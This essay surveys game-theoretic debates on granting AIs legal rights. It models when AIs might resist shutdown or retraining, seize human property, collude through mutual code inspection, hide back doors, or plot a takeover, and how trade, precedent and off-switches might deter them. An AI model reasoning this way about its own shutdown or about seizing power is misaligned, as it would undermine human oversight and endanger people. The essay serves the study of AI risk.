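Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that no longer needs people. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the three scholars who proposed the algorithmic corporation, think AIs may still need people long after outperforming them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they propose giving capable AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue over harm done to them, as companies already can. They argue that humans and AIs would then earn so much from ordinary trade that neither would want to destroy the other. The AIs they have in mind pursue their own long-term goals, which only partly match what people want.

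### A game that ends with the first attack

Under current law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. Salib and Goldstein expect a company to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals match the company's by 40% if it could have one whose goals match by 80%. The AI has reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goals after a shutdown. Threatening to punish it for resisting won't deter it, because it already expects to be shut down or retrained.

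They model this as a game in which humans and AIs each decide once whether to attack. Attacks by humans include shutting the AI down or retraining it. An attack by the AI is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. In each cell, the AI's payoff comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

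Whatever the other side does, each side earns more by attacking, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked. The order of the payoffs matters more than their size, and that order rests on the assumptions that fighting destroys resources, that a successful attacker takes what is left, and that attacking is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game.

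A law against deleting AIs may not be enough to keep the peace. In the paper's example, such a law lets humans put the AI to work for human goals, which earns humans 3,500 and the AI 1,500. The AI obeys because a war would earn it only 1,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to satisfy both sides, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. The AI would also have trouble believing the promise. It would be giving up its chance to attack in return for a protection that costs humans money and that they could later withdraw, which would leave it open to hold-up by humans.

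### What trade adds

Suppose an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing power. In Salib and Goldstein's model, honest trade gives each side a payoff of 3, and no trade gives each side 1. A cheat who takes the goods without giving anything in return gets 5 and leaves its partner with 0. If a court makes the cheat compensate its partner, each side ends up with 2, so neither gains by cheating. A court can enforce a series of vaccine contracts, but it could not enforce an agreement between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because a successful attacker would leave no court to sue in.

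The two sides now choose each round between trading and attacking, and an attack ends the game.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade honestly |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades honestly | 0, 5,000 | 3, 3 each round, and play continues |

After 1,667 rounds of honest trade, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and say that including it would generally just require more rounds. This is true only if the players are very patient. With a discount factor of δ per round, endless trade is worth 3/(1−δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, endless trade is worth 3,000, so no number of rounds is enough. More frequent trade makes the condition easier to meet. With one round a day, a yearly discount factor of about 0.80 is enough, but with one round a month it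 has to be about 0.993.

The model also assumes that an attacker loses everything it has already earned. An AI that had made 6,000 from trade would fall back to 5,000 by attacking. In reality, it would probably keep its earlier gains and add the 5,000, so only the prospect of future trade would restrain it. The assumption changes the result of the three-round game in the article's appendix, where trade earns 4 a round and attacking a peaceful partner earns 10. Three rounds of trade earn 12, which is more than 10. But an attacker that kept its first two payments would finish with 18, so peace would fail in the last round and therefore in the earlier ones, as in the chain-store game. Salib and Goldstein say that cooperation requires a game with no predetermined number of rounds.

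Even when trade is worth more than an attack, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant AIs rights early, while humans could still take everything an AI produces. Giving up that income would be an expensive way for humans to show that they intend to trade.

Salib and Goldstein cite some evidence that trade discourages war, a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. But what benefits a country may not benefit the people who make its decisions. Salib and Goldstein also quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the property of merchants it accused of secretly practicing Judaism and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, so the country lost trade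 while the Inquisition kept the proceeds. A model that treats "humans" or "AIs" as a single player leaves out this kind of conflict within each side.

### How powerful the AI can be

Salib and Goldstein claim their result only for AIs of "moderate power." Humans can reliably control a low-power AI, so it has nothing to gain by attacking. A high-power AI could reliably overpower humanity. They place a wide range of roughly human-level systems between these extremes. These systems could do great damage but would risk a lot in a war.

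Salib and Goldstein use an example to show why both sides would prefer peace to war. If war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each would expect to end up with 40%. Both would therefore prefer a peaceful split that gave each of them more than 40%. If the AI then became 95% likely to win and war would destroy only 5%, the AI would expect about 90% from fighting and humans about 5%. Both would still prefer some peaceful split, but the AI would accept nothing below 90%. If it had earlier agreed to half, it could now demand most of the humans' share without fighting. Avoiding war is therefore a weaker result than keeping an agreement, and Salib and Goldstein's argument is about avoiding war.

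No bargain is possible with an AI that could win while losing almost nothing and had no use for people. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would then make no difference: "We are dead either way." They think an AI would have to be extraordinarily strong to be in this position, with cheap weapons that killed people before they could respond and left the world's resources intact.

A moderate-power AI might use its earnings to become powerful enough to do without people. An objection published with *Beyond Control*, an online essay that makes a similar case for AI rights, is that the AI economy could outgrow humanity until AIs could ignore people. Salib and Goldstein suggest attaching duties to the rights, such as forbidding AIs to improve their own capabilities without human oversight and requiring them to report how they use computing power. They would also have people prepare to cripple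 the production of advanced chips in an emergency, a step that would harm an AI more than it harmed people.

### Could reputation replace the courts?

Daniel Filan, in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2025 podcast interview, asked why these small trades need contract law, since going to court often costs more than the goods are worth and a company that cheats its customers soon faces complaints online. Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot in ordinary commerce, but he thinks it depends on law in the background. Under current rules, a company could legally empty an account that its AI had built up by honest trading. He doubted that Apple could do business if whoever held its bank passwords could legally take its money.

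Salib cited Robert Ellickson's *Order Without Law* (1991), which describes people settling disputes through informal norms and reputation. He thinks such systems work best in small, close-knit communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly. Salib and Goldstein expect an economy with advanced AIs to be large, complex and full of strangers, so they conclude it will need courts.

Their model looks more like Ellickson's community than like that economy. It has two players who meet every round, and Salib and Goldstein say that millions of copies of one AI might act as a single decision-maker. Without a court, a player who cheats in their trading game gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in every later round if its partner stops trading. Both sides will trade honestly if δ is at least 0.5. Preventing an attack requires a δ of at least 0.9994, so any players patient enough to keep the peace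 would also trade honestly without courts.

The case for law has to rest on facts the model leaves out. Billions of people would deal with AIs, and most would have no way to check a stranger's complaint. Open agent registries work badly for the same reason. Current law also favors the owner who takes the AI's earnings, and changing that could make a large difference.

But courts restrain a party only while someone can enforce their judgments against it. The judges at the Champagne fairs could make merchants pay one another, but they could not stop Philip IV from robbing them. Similarly, contract law could protect AIs from people and people from weaker AIs, but once an AI became dominant, it would obey a human court only if it still valued what people had to offer.

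### What comparative advantage guarantees

Salib and Goldstein argue that people could have something to offer even if AIs were better at every task. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others would by doing it. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty would need an hour and charges $300. Alice should hire Betty, because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

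The AI counterpart to Alice wants only to find prime numbers and has a limited supply of computer chips. It might hire people to maintain its servers so that its chips could keep searching. Suppose, for illustration, that a person needs ten hours to service a server rack. The AI would pay at most the value of the chip time it saves by hiring them.

| | Chip-hours the AI needs for the job | Value of a chip-hour in its best use | Highest hourly wage |
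|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 | $200 | $20 |
| AI ten times better at its best use only | 1 | $2,000 | $200 |
| AI ten times better at both | 0.1 | $2,000 | $20 |
| AI ten times better at servicing racks only | 0.1 | $200 | $2 |
| Chips become plentiful | 1 | $10 | $1 |

Salib and Goldstein say that more powerful AIs would generally gain more from hiring people. In this example, that happens only if the AI improves faster at its favorite work than at servicing racks. Competition among workers can also push wages far below the maximum. If a person needs $3 an hour to live, nobody could survive on the wages in the last two rows, although taking the job would still be slightly better than earning nothing.

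Salib accepted in the interview that an oversupply of workers could drive wages almost to zero. Filan added that explaining a job to a person might cost a very advanced AI more than doing it. Salib agreed that such costs prevent some trades that would otherwise benefit both sides.

Comparative advantage also leaves out theft, because it compares trading only with not trading. Suppose a worker saves the AI $10,000 a year after wages, but the land and electricity that keep the worker alive would be worth $15,000 a year to it. The AI gains from hiring the worker, but it gains more by taking the land and electricity. Salib and Goldstein recognize this danger. An AI short of chips can pay people in electricity, but one short of electricity would have strong reason to seize the power supply and let people starve.

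### If human contributions lose value each year

Salib and Goldstein point out that land and minerals protect their owners only until the AI has bought what it wants. Native American nations had the same problem once they had sold most of their land. People could lease land instead, but a lease depends on their being able to evict the tenant.

People's consent is valuable to an AI because willing workers and neighbors are easier to deal with than resisting ones, but it becomes less valuable as force becomes easier to use. Legal recognition may stay valuable for longer than either labor or consent. People can provide it easily, and an AI that wants to use banks or enforce contracts can't produce it alone. It can also help people discipline AIs, since Salib and Goldstein would fine AIs that broke the rules or bar them from some kinds of business. But legal recognition is valuable only while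 people control the banks and courts.

If the total value of these contributions falls far enough, the self-enforcement condition fails. Suppose trade with people is worth 100 to an AI this year, seizing everything they own would bring it a one-time gain of 1,000, and its yearly δ is 0.95. If the AI waits a year to attack, it gains 100 from trade, but the present value of the seizure falls from 1,000 to 950. It therefore waits as long as a year's trade is worth at least 50.

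| Yearly fall in the value of trade | First year in which the AI prefers to attack |
|---|---|
| 0% | Never |
| 2% | 36 |
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 8 |
| 20% | 5 |

Years of honest trade would not show that the AI meant to keep the peace. If the gain from seizure grew by 6% a year, the AI would always prefer to wait another year to seize, even if it no longer valued trade.

If people expect an attack in year 8 and can still disable the AI today, they have reason to do it now, and the AI has reason to strike before they do. Filan asked how worried one should be about such early attacks, and Salib answered "medium worried." He agreed that if the end of worthwhile trade were foreseeable, war would probably start now. Filan suggested that both sides might foresee it, since AIs may be easier to improve than people. Salib replied that it is hard to tell when trade would stop being worthwhile.

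Filan then asked whether people should avoid investigating the question. Salib briefly considered this but decided that knowing more would probably help people shape the outcome. He suggested using the early years, when trade is clearly worthwhile, to bring AIs under rules that would slow their progress. An AI might accept such rules in return for legal rights, depending on how it rated its chances in a war.

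Salib offered the United States and Guatemala as an example of lasting trade between very unequal parties. The United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources, but it finds buying coffee cheaper. The example is awkward because the CIA helped overthrow Guatemala's elected government in 1954, after that government took unused land from an American fruit company. Guatemalan coffee also stays useful to Americans, whereas what humans can offer AIs may become less useful over time.

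If people could shut down a hostile AI, they would still be able to threaten it after their work had lost its value. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) reports that some experts fear legal rights for AIs would outlaw an off-switch. It argues that the law already balances one party's rights against another's, and that a fair procedure could determine when the switch is used. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that people can take an AI offline temporarily without permanently harming it. Requiring a hearing before a shutdown would also make it harder for a company to demand better terms from an AI by threatening to shut it down, though a hearing might be too slow to stop an attack already under way.

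Salib and Goldstein think even an unreliable switch would help. Suppose it has a 30% chance of stopping an attack and leaving the AI with nothing. The expected gain from seizure falls from 1,000 to 700, so the AI keeps trading until a year's trade is worth less than 35. If the value of trade falls by 10% a year, the switch postpones the attack from year 8 to year 11. If the value of trade eventually falls to zero, only a deterrent strong enough to make the AI expect to lose by attacking would prevent the attack altogether.

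## The dispute over whether AIs would respect human property to protect their own

The peace Salib and Goldstein describe holds only while AIs gain enough from trading with people. Once human work is worth nothing to AIs, humans have nothing to withhold and so no way to punish a breach. Only third parties could then punish an AI, and the only ones strong enough would be other AIs. Deterrence therefore depends on whether an AI that robbed humans would lose anything in its dealings with other AIs.

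Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, thinks AIs would respect human property to protect their own. He proposes letting AIs earn wages, make contracts and own anything a person can own. He has in mind future AIs with lasting goals, and he doesn't assume they will want to hire anyone. He expects AIs to leave humans' investments alone even if humans live entirely off them. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could respect one another's property while taking everything humans have.

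### Why robbing one owner would alarm the others

Secure property lets people make plans without fighting over who may use what, and it gives them a reason to work and invest. Assadi argues that if a coalition of AIs took everything humans owned, every remaining owner would learn that such coalitions can form and succeed. An AI's own wealth would then be less secure, and there would be less to buy with it, because others would work and invest less for fear of being next.

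Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. The government nationalized industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and tried to eliminate private trade. In AXRP's *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Daniel Filan, he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and many of the people the Bolsheviks robbed were peasants who grew the country's food. Humans living off dividends, by contrast, would produce nothing, so taking their shares would reduce output only if it frightened the AIs who did the work.

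Alaska is a closer comparison. Its property is worth about $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other forty-nine states could strip Alaskans of their rights by constitutional amendment, and they would win a civil war. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterward. Filan added that Alaskans would fight back, and that he can easily imagine himself in an Alaskan's position. An AI might not imagine itself in a human's position.

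Assadi thinks AIs could respect property without human feelings about it. Hunter-gatherers expect a skilled hunter to give his kill to the group, and they may ridicule, ostracize or even murder one who keeps it. He concludes that modern property rights come from the need to coordinate rather than from instinct. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could work and invest to buy them, and it would rebel only if it expected to get more paperclips that way. But hunter-gatherers also show that a society can last for a very long time without giving its most productive members secure property, so respect for all owners is one of several stable rules.

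### Three kinds of AI

Assadi's central example is an economy that runs on three kinds of AI after humans have stopped working. The A AIs are the least capable, the B AIs are better, and the C AIs are the best, but all three do useful work. Assadi expects the A AIs to object to any proposal to seize human property, because the seizure would leave them as the weakest owners.

Filan objected that the A AIs could support a rule that takes property only from owners who produce nothing, since the AIs work and humans don't. Assadi replied that the A AIs will also produce nothing once better models take over their jobs. They will then be in the same position humans were in, still owning their savings, and the rule they supported would let the other AIs take those savings.

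This reply works only if an A AI still has something to lose after it becomes obsolete, but it might avoid becoming obsolete by upgrading itself. Assadi asks why humans couldn't upgrade themselves too, but Filan suspects AIs would find it easier, since their designers can plan for it. An A AI could also spend its savings while it still had a job, or leave them to a newer AI with the same goals. The newer AI would be useful, so the usefulness rule would protect the money. Humans could do the same only if they knew how to build an AI that shared their goals, and then they would have much less to fear.

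The C AIs may never expect to become obsolete. Filan imagined that they made up 60% of the workforce and lesser AIs 40%. Assadi answered that seizing human property might frighten the lesser AIs into striking or demanding higher wages. Filan pointed out that the C AIs could kill the lesser AIs and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, whereas the conquerors of Alaska could not fill it with copies of themselves. Assadi thought the threatened AIs could wreck their own computers first. He also expected small, cheap models to remain better suited to simple, repetitive jobs, in which case the C AIs would have to replace the workers they had killed.

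### The farmer and the hen

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a man who takes eggs from his hen does not gain a reputation for stealing from people. Two AIs could likewise agree never to touch each other's property and still take whatever humans own. The AIs would have a reputation for robbing humans but not each other, much as a government can cheat foreign banks and still be known for always paying its contractors.

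The comparison shows that such a reputation is possible, but not that it would arise among AIs. The farmer's neighbors know that they will never become hens, while an AI may well expect to become weak and idle. Yudkowsky and Soares are right if AIs think the humans lost their property because they were human, and Assadi is right if AIs think the humans lost it because they could not defend themselves.

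Assadi argued that people don't trade with animals mainly because animals cannot understand an offer. He borrowed an example from the writer Katja Grace, in which ants could clean inside pipes if anyone could explain the job and the pay. But AIs will be able to talk to humans. He also pointed out that Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, although the man could not understand Amazon's contracts and software. Filan suspected that AIs would come to coordinate in ways as far beyond humans as a joint-stock company is beyond an ant. Assadi expected humans to keep the simpler rights they could understand.

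But courts and police, which are stronger than Amazon, also protect the ice cream seller. His safety shows that very unequal parties can share a legal system when someone more powerful than either enforces it. Humans would have to rely on the AIs themselves to enforce the legal system they shared.

Filan then asked whether, if Assadi is right about precedent, people who expect AIs to surpass them should stop killing pigs, so as not to teach AIs that the strong may kill the weak. Assadi answered that pigs don't observe a rule against killing either, and that most people have never wondered how AIs will treat them. He conceded that perhaps he should become a vegetarian again. Filan's impression was that people who work on AI risk are vegetarian more often than the general public, but that most of them still eat meat. If that is right, worry about precedent does not seem to have changed most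 of their diets, though they have thought hard about being overtaken.

### Programs that read each other

A party's record matters because its partners cannot see directly what it will do next. If AIs could see this in one another, they would learn nothing new from how one of them treated humans, and that AI could rob humans without losing the others' trust. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs may be able to inspect one another's minds, or redesign themselves to be easier to check. Two AIs could also build a third that both trusted to carry out their agreement.

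FairBot, a program that reads its partner's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the partner will, shows how inspection could replace reputation. Two FairBots seem unable to cooperate, since each must first prove that the other will.

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves this circularity. Löb showed that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" about some statement, it can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate." If it were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, and the statement would be true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both FairBots cooperate. Each FairBot then finds the proof and cooperates, even if the two are written in different programming languages.

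A human cannot take part, because the method rewards honesty only toward a partner who can detect dishonesty. If FairBot were going to defect, another FairBot would fail to find a proof that it would cooperate, and would defect too. A human who can't read the code will act the same way whether or not the program is going to cooperate, so the program gains nothing by cooperating. *If Anyone Builds It* also describes PrudentBot, which defects against some easily exploited programs but cooperates with others that provably cooperate with it. A human who trusts an AI without being able to check it is in much the same position as the programs PrudentBot exploits.

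Assadi replies that real AIs are neural networks, which are opaque even to themselves and much more like brains than short programs. If two AIs built a third to enforce a treaty, one could hide a back door in it that the less capable one might not notice. Filan pointed out that an AI's developers can keep its training data and examine every neuron, which nobody can do with a human. Yudkowsky and Soares use proof only as a stand-in for other kinds of reasoning and don't expect AIs to rely on proofs. Nobody yet knows how well advanced AIs will be able to read one another.

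Even with good inspection, some AIs might have to rely on precedent. An A AI may be no better than a human at checking a C AI, and no AI can inspect the future models that could rob it once it is obsolete. In both cases, the AI would have to look at how stronger AIs have treated weaker owners. A jointly built guardian could protect retired AIs, but the A AIs would first have to be able to check the guardian.

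### One AI or many

Both sides agree that precedent does nothing to restrain a single AI that can defeat everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares think it plausible that one AI will dominate, though they don't claim it must. They add that several AIs might merge or build one successor to represent them all.

Assadi expects slower change. He relies on a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of what happens when AIs improve AI software, where r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1, because better software does more research and so produces still better software, and dies out if r is below 1. Assadi thinks the noisy evidence gives roughly even odds that r has been above 1 in recent years. But AI companies were also adding chips and data during those years, whereas in a sudden burst of self-improvement,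 AIs would have only their existing chips and the data they could produce themselves. He therefore puts the chance of such a burst at 5% to 10%.

His other reason is that AIs and humans have very different mixtures of abilities. When he wrote, around the start of 2026, the best models could solve mathematical olympiad problems but had trouble booking a flight. Examples like this go out of date quickly, but his argument depends only on people and various AIs remaining useful to one another long enough for the AIs to acquire savings and contracts under existing law.

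Assadi contrasts this with Tasmania, where British settlers in the nineteenth century killed or removed almost all of the Aboriginal population. He considers it the most plausible case of total expropriation that paid off for those who did it. The settlers had far better technology, and the two peoples had never shared a system of property. If change is slow, AIs will at least start inside the human property system, though they may not stay in it.

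The table sets out what each side has to assume.

| | Human property is safe if | Human property is in danger if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | Several matter, and none can win alone | One dominates, or several act as one |
| Inspection | AIs still judge one another by past conduct | AIs can verify one another's intentions |
| Obsolescence | Many AIs expect to own property after they stop working | The AIs with most of the power expect to stay useful |
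| Meaning of the seizure | AIs see a threat to every weak owner | AIs see a threat only to humans |

Assadi's argument needs all four conditions in the middle column to hold, at least roughly. Any one of those in the last column could ruin it. He guesses that the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement would be 5% to 10% if society adopted his proposal, and perhaps twice that if it didn't.

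### How much fear would be enough?

A simple illustration shows how strong the precedent has to be. Suppose humans hold a share s of all wealth. The AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already owns, so an AI with wealth w ends up with w/(1 − s). The precedent raises the chance that this AI will itself be expropriated later from zero to q. Being expropriated would cost it a fraction D of the present value of its wealth. After the seizure, the AI can therefore expect to have

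w × (1 − Dq)/(1 − s).

This is less than the w it started with, and so the seizure does not pay, if

**D × q > s.**

| Human share of wealth (s) | Lowest q that deters if the AI would lose half (D = 0.5) | Lowest q that deters if the AI would lose everything (D = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1% |
| 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 50% | none | 50% |

The two sides seem to assume different human shares of property. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the future to a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They predict that the human residents would soon be in charge, and they find it absurd that AIs would go on pretending that slow primates control almost everything on Earth. If humans owned that much, the risk of setting a precedent would rarely be enough to stop AIs from taking it. Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually, simply because they will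 earn and invest more. He therefore has a small human share in mind, and his Alaska example fits that case because the state holds only a tiny share of American wealth.

The most dangerous period would then be one in which AIs could already defeat humans but humans still owned a great deal. Suppose humans start with 80% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 5% a year while that of AIs grows by 20%. The human share would fall to half in about ten years and to 5% in about thirty-two. If AIs became strong enough in year ten to seize everything humans owned, they could gain about half of all wealth by doing so.

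The precedent also weakens if the danger to the AI is far off, so an AI that expects a long career has less reason to worry about how the retired are treated. Suppose an AI has a yearly discount factor δ of 0.95 and draws the same income from its wealth every year. Losing everything in twenty years would reduce the present value of its wealth by 36% (D), so with a human share of 5%, q has to exceed 14%. If the loss would come in fifty years, D is only about 8%, and q has to exceed 65%.

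The seizure may hurt the AIs in ways other than setting a precedent. Assadi notes that insurgents can do a lot of damage even when they lose. If fighting, strikes and lost investment destroyed 5% of all wealth, the AIs would gain nothing by taking a 5% human share, even if none of them feared losing its own property next.

Different AIs would also have different values of q. With a human share of 5% and D at 0.5, an A AI that sees a 30% chance of being next would oppose the seizure, while a C AI that sees a 2% chance would favor it. The outcome would then depend on how much power each kind held. Yudkowsky and Soares would put q near zero for all of them, since they think robbing humans is no evidence of how AIs would treat one another. The formula takes q as given, so it cannot settle that disagreement.

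### Can a norm outlast the AIs that began it?

Human owners would need protection from AIs built long after the ones that first agreed to respect their property. Economists have studied a similar problem among people, who retire and die while their institutions carry on. Peter Hammond (1975) analyzed a game in which each person works in one period and depends on the next generation in the following one. A worker gets nothing back from the old person she supports, but she supports him anyway if she expects the next generation to support only those who did their duty.

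Jacques Crémer (1986) applied the idea to organizations. Members who are about to retire have no reason to work hard, but younger members do, because they want to benefit later from the work of those who join after them. Michihiro Kandori (1992) extended the folk theorem to games of this kind. If players live long enough and their lives overlap enough, they can sustain almost any outcome that immortal players could.

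A norm can therefore outlast everyone who started it, as long as later players know what earlier ones did. The same reasoning could apply to AIs that work, become obsolete and live off their property. Suppose a working AI can take 25 from obsolete AIs and 10 from humans. If later AIs spare it in turn, its property will be worth 50 to it in retirement, or 40 today with a discount factor of 0.8. The table shows the AI's expected payoff from each choice under two norms.

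| What the working AI does | "Respect all owners" | "Respect only AI owners" |
|---|---|---|
| Robs nobody | 40 | 40 |
| Robs humans only | 10 | 50 |
| Robs obsolete AIs only | 25 | 25 |
| Robs both | 35 | 35 |

The AI does best by robbing nobody if later AIs respect all owners, but by robbing the humans and sparing the obsolete AIs if they respect only AI owners. Later AIs have a reason to punish thieves, because taking a thief's property brings them 25 and does not make them thieves. The two norms differ only in whether someone who robs humans counts as a thief, and each sustains itself once AIs expect it. A norm that protects nobody also sustains itself, because an AI that expects to lose its property whatever it does will take the 35 now.

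This argument requires that no generation of AIs know it is the last. Filan raised the possibility that AI design might one day reach its physical limits. If everyone could see that a certain model would be the final one, that model would have no successors to fear, and each earlier generation, back to the present, would lose its reason for restraint in turn, as in the chain-store game. Assadi thinks such limits are very far away. He suggests that even after AIs reach them, changing fashions could make the best-designed AIs obsolete.

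Hammond's game also shows a weakness in the humans' position, because the first old generation receives support without ever having supported anyone. The first workers would rather keep their money and start the system with their own retirement. Humans would be in the place of that first old generation, since AIs could decide that the norm begins with the first obsolete AIs. If each new generation could make the same excuse, the system would never start, which is essentially Assadi's warning about precedent. But the line between humans and AIs may be so clear that AIs could exclude humans without later generations being able to use the same excuse against them.

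### Which norm would AIs adopt?

AIs would begin under laws that protect human owners, and changing to another norm is risky for whoever moves first. Suppose humans own a share s of all wealth, and each AI is deciding whether to join a plot to seize it. If the plot succeeds, the wealth of an AI that joined grows from w to w/(1 − s). If it fails, the other AIs confiscate everything the plotters own. An AI that stays out keeps w either way. Leaving aside the precedent a seizure would set, an AI gains on average by joining only if the plot's chance of success is greater than 1 − s. It would have to be more than 95% sure of success if humans own 5% of wealth, and more than 50% sure if they own half.

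*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a blog post, explains why plots like this are hard to organize. The plotters must sound out a majority without anyone reporting them, and those they approach risk punishment just for keeping quiet. These obstacles don't depend on human kindness, so they might restrain AIs as well. They work best when many AIs hold similar amounts of power. If three AIs were as strong as everyone else combined, they could arrange a takeover much more easily than millions could.

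But the same post warns that an obvious dividing line between humans and AIs would make the plot easier. Each AI would expect the others to take the AI side, and so would think success more likely. The robbery would also look like a special case, so the AIs would be less afraid of being next. The post therefore recommends having many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures, all under the same laws. Assadi wants to give AIs rights for a similar reason, since AIs without rights would all share a grievance against humans. Shared laws would blur the line, but AIs would still need chips and electricity where humans need food, and anyone could still tell them apart.

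The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of the case for shared law in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree cares less about whether the locals share her values than about whether they will respect her savings. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with humans, he expects humans' retirement savings to buy them a comfortable, if not central, place. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this condition would hold, because they see no reason for AIs to extend their own law to humans.

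In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson also suggests paying for loyalty. He is responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, whose ideal was AI systems that provably have benign values and pass them on to every system they create. Hanson thinks it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones, under contract, to preserve particular loyalties. But payment alone would not protect human owners. Suppose some property earns 5 at the start of each year, which makes it worth 100 when δ is 0.95. An AI that could take the property without losing anything would accept no less than the full 5 a year to leave it alone, which would leave the owner with nothing. A smaller fee can work only if the AI would also lose something by stealing.

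Assadi thinks developers will find it fairly easy to align the first AIs, so that they want what their makers want. His proposal would give companies an extra reason to do so, because an AI that owned its wages would share them with its maker only if it chose to. Filan objected that a company able to train an AI to hand over its wages could train it to do anything else, so property rights would hardly be needed. Assadi agreed that this would be true if alignment were guaranteed to last. But he expects values to drift as AIs produce later AIs, and he hopes that by then property law will protect people instead.

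AIs might also take much of what humans own without openly breaking the law. If they could vote, they could tax land so heavily that only the owner of a data center could afford to keep any. The tax would apply equally to everyone and would not look like theft, though it would also ruin an obsolete AI living off its land. Assadi's own view of history also allows for large losses. He considers Jefferson's plan for the Native American nations economically rational, though not necessarily just, and says it would have left them with perhaps a tenth of their land after partly coerced sales. Humans could lose most of their property even without the total seizure that his argument addresses.

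Filan also worried that respect for property might be hard to restore once someone had broken it. He imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of seizing some human property, even though doing so would be a mistake. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would do this is about 63%. Once one did, the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi accepted that a chain reaction was possible, but thought AIs might police one another to prevent it. For this to work, they would have to punish the first thief before the rest decided that robbing humans was normal. If they waited until humans had lost everything, restoring the old norm would mean giving the property back, and an AI that expected the others to respect only AI owners would have no reason to return it.
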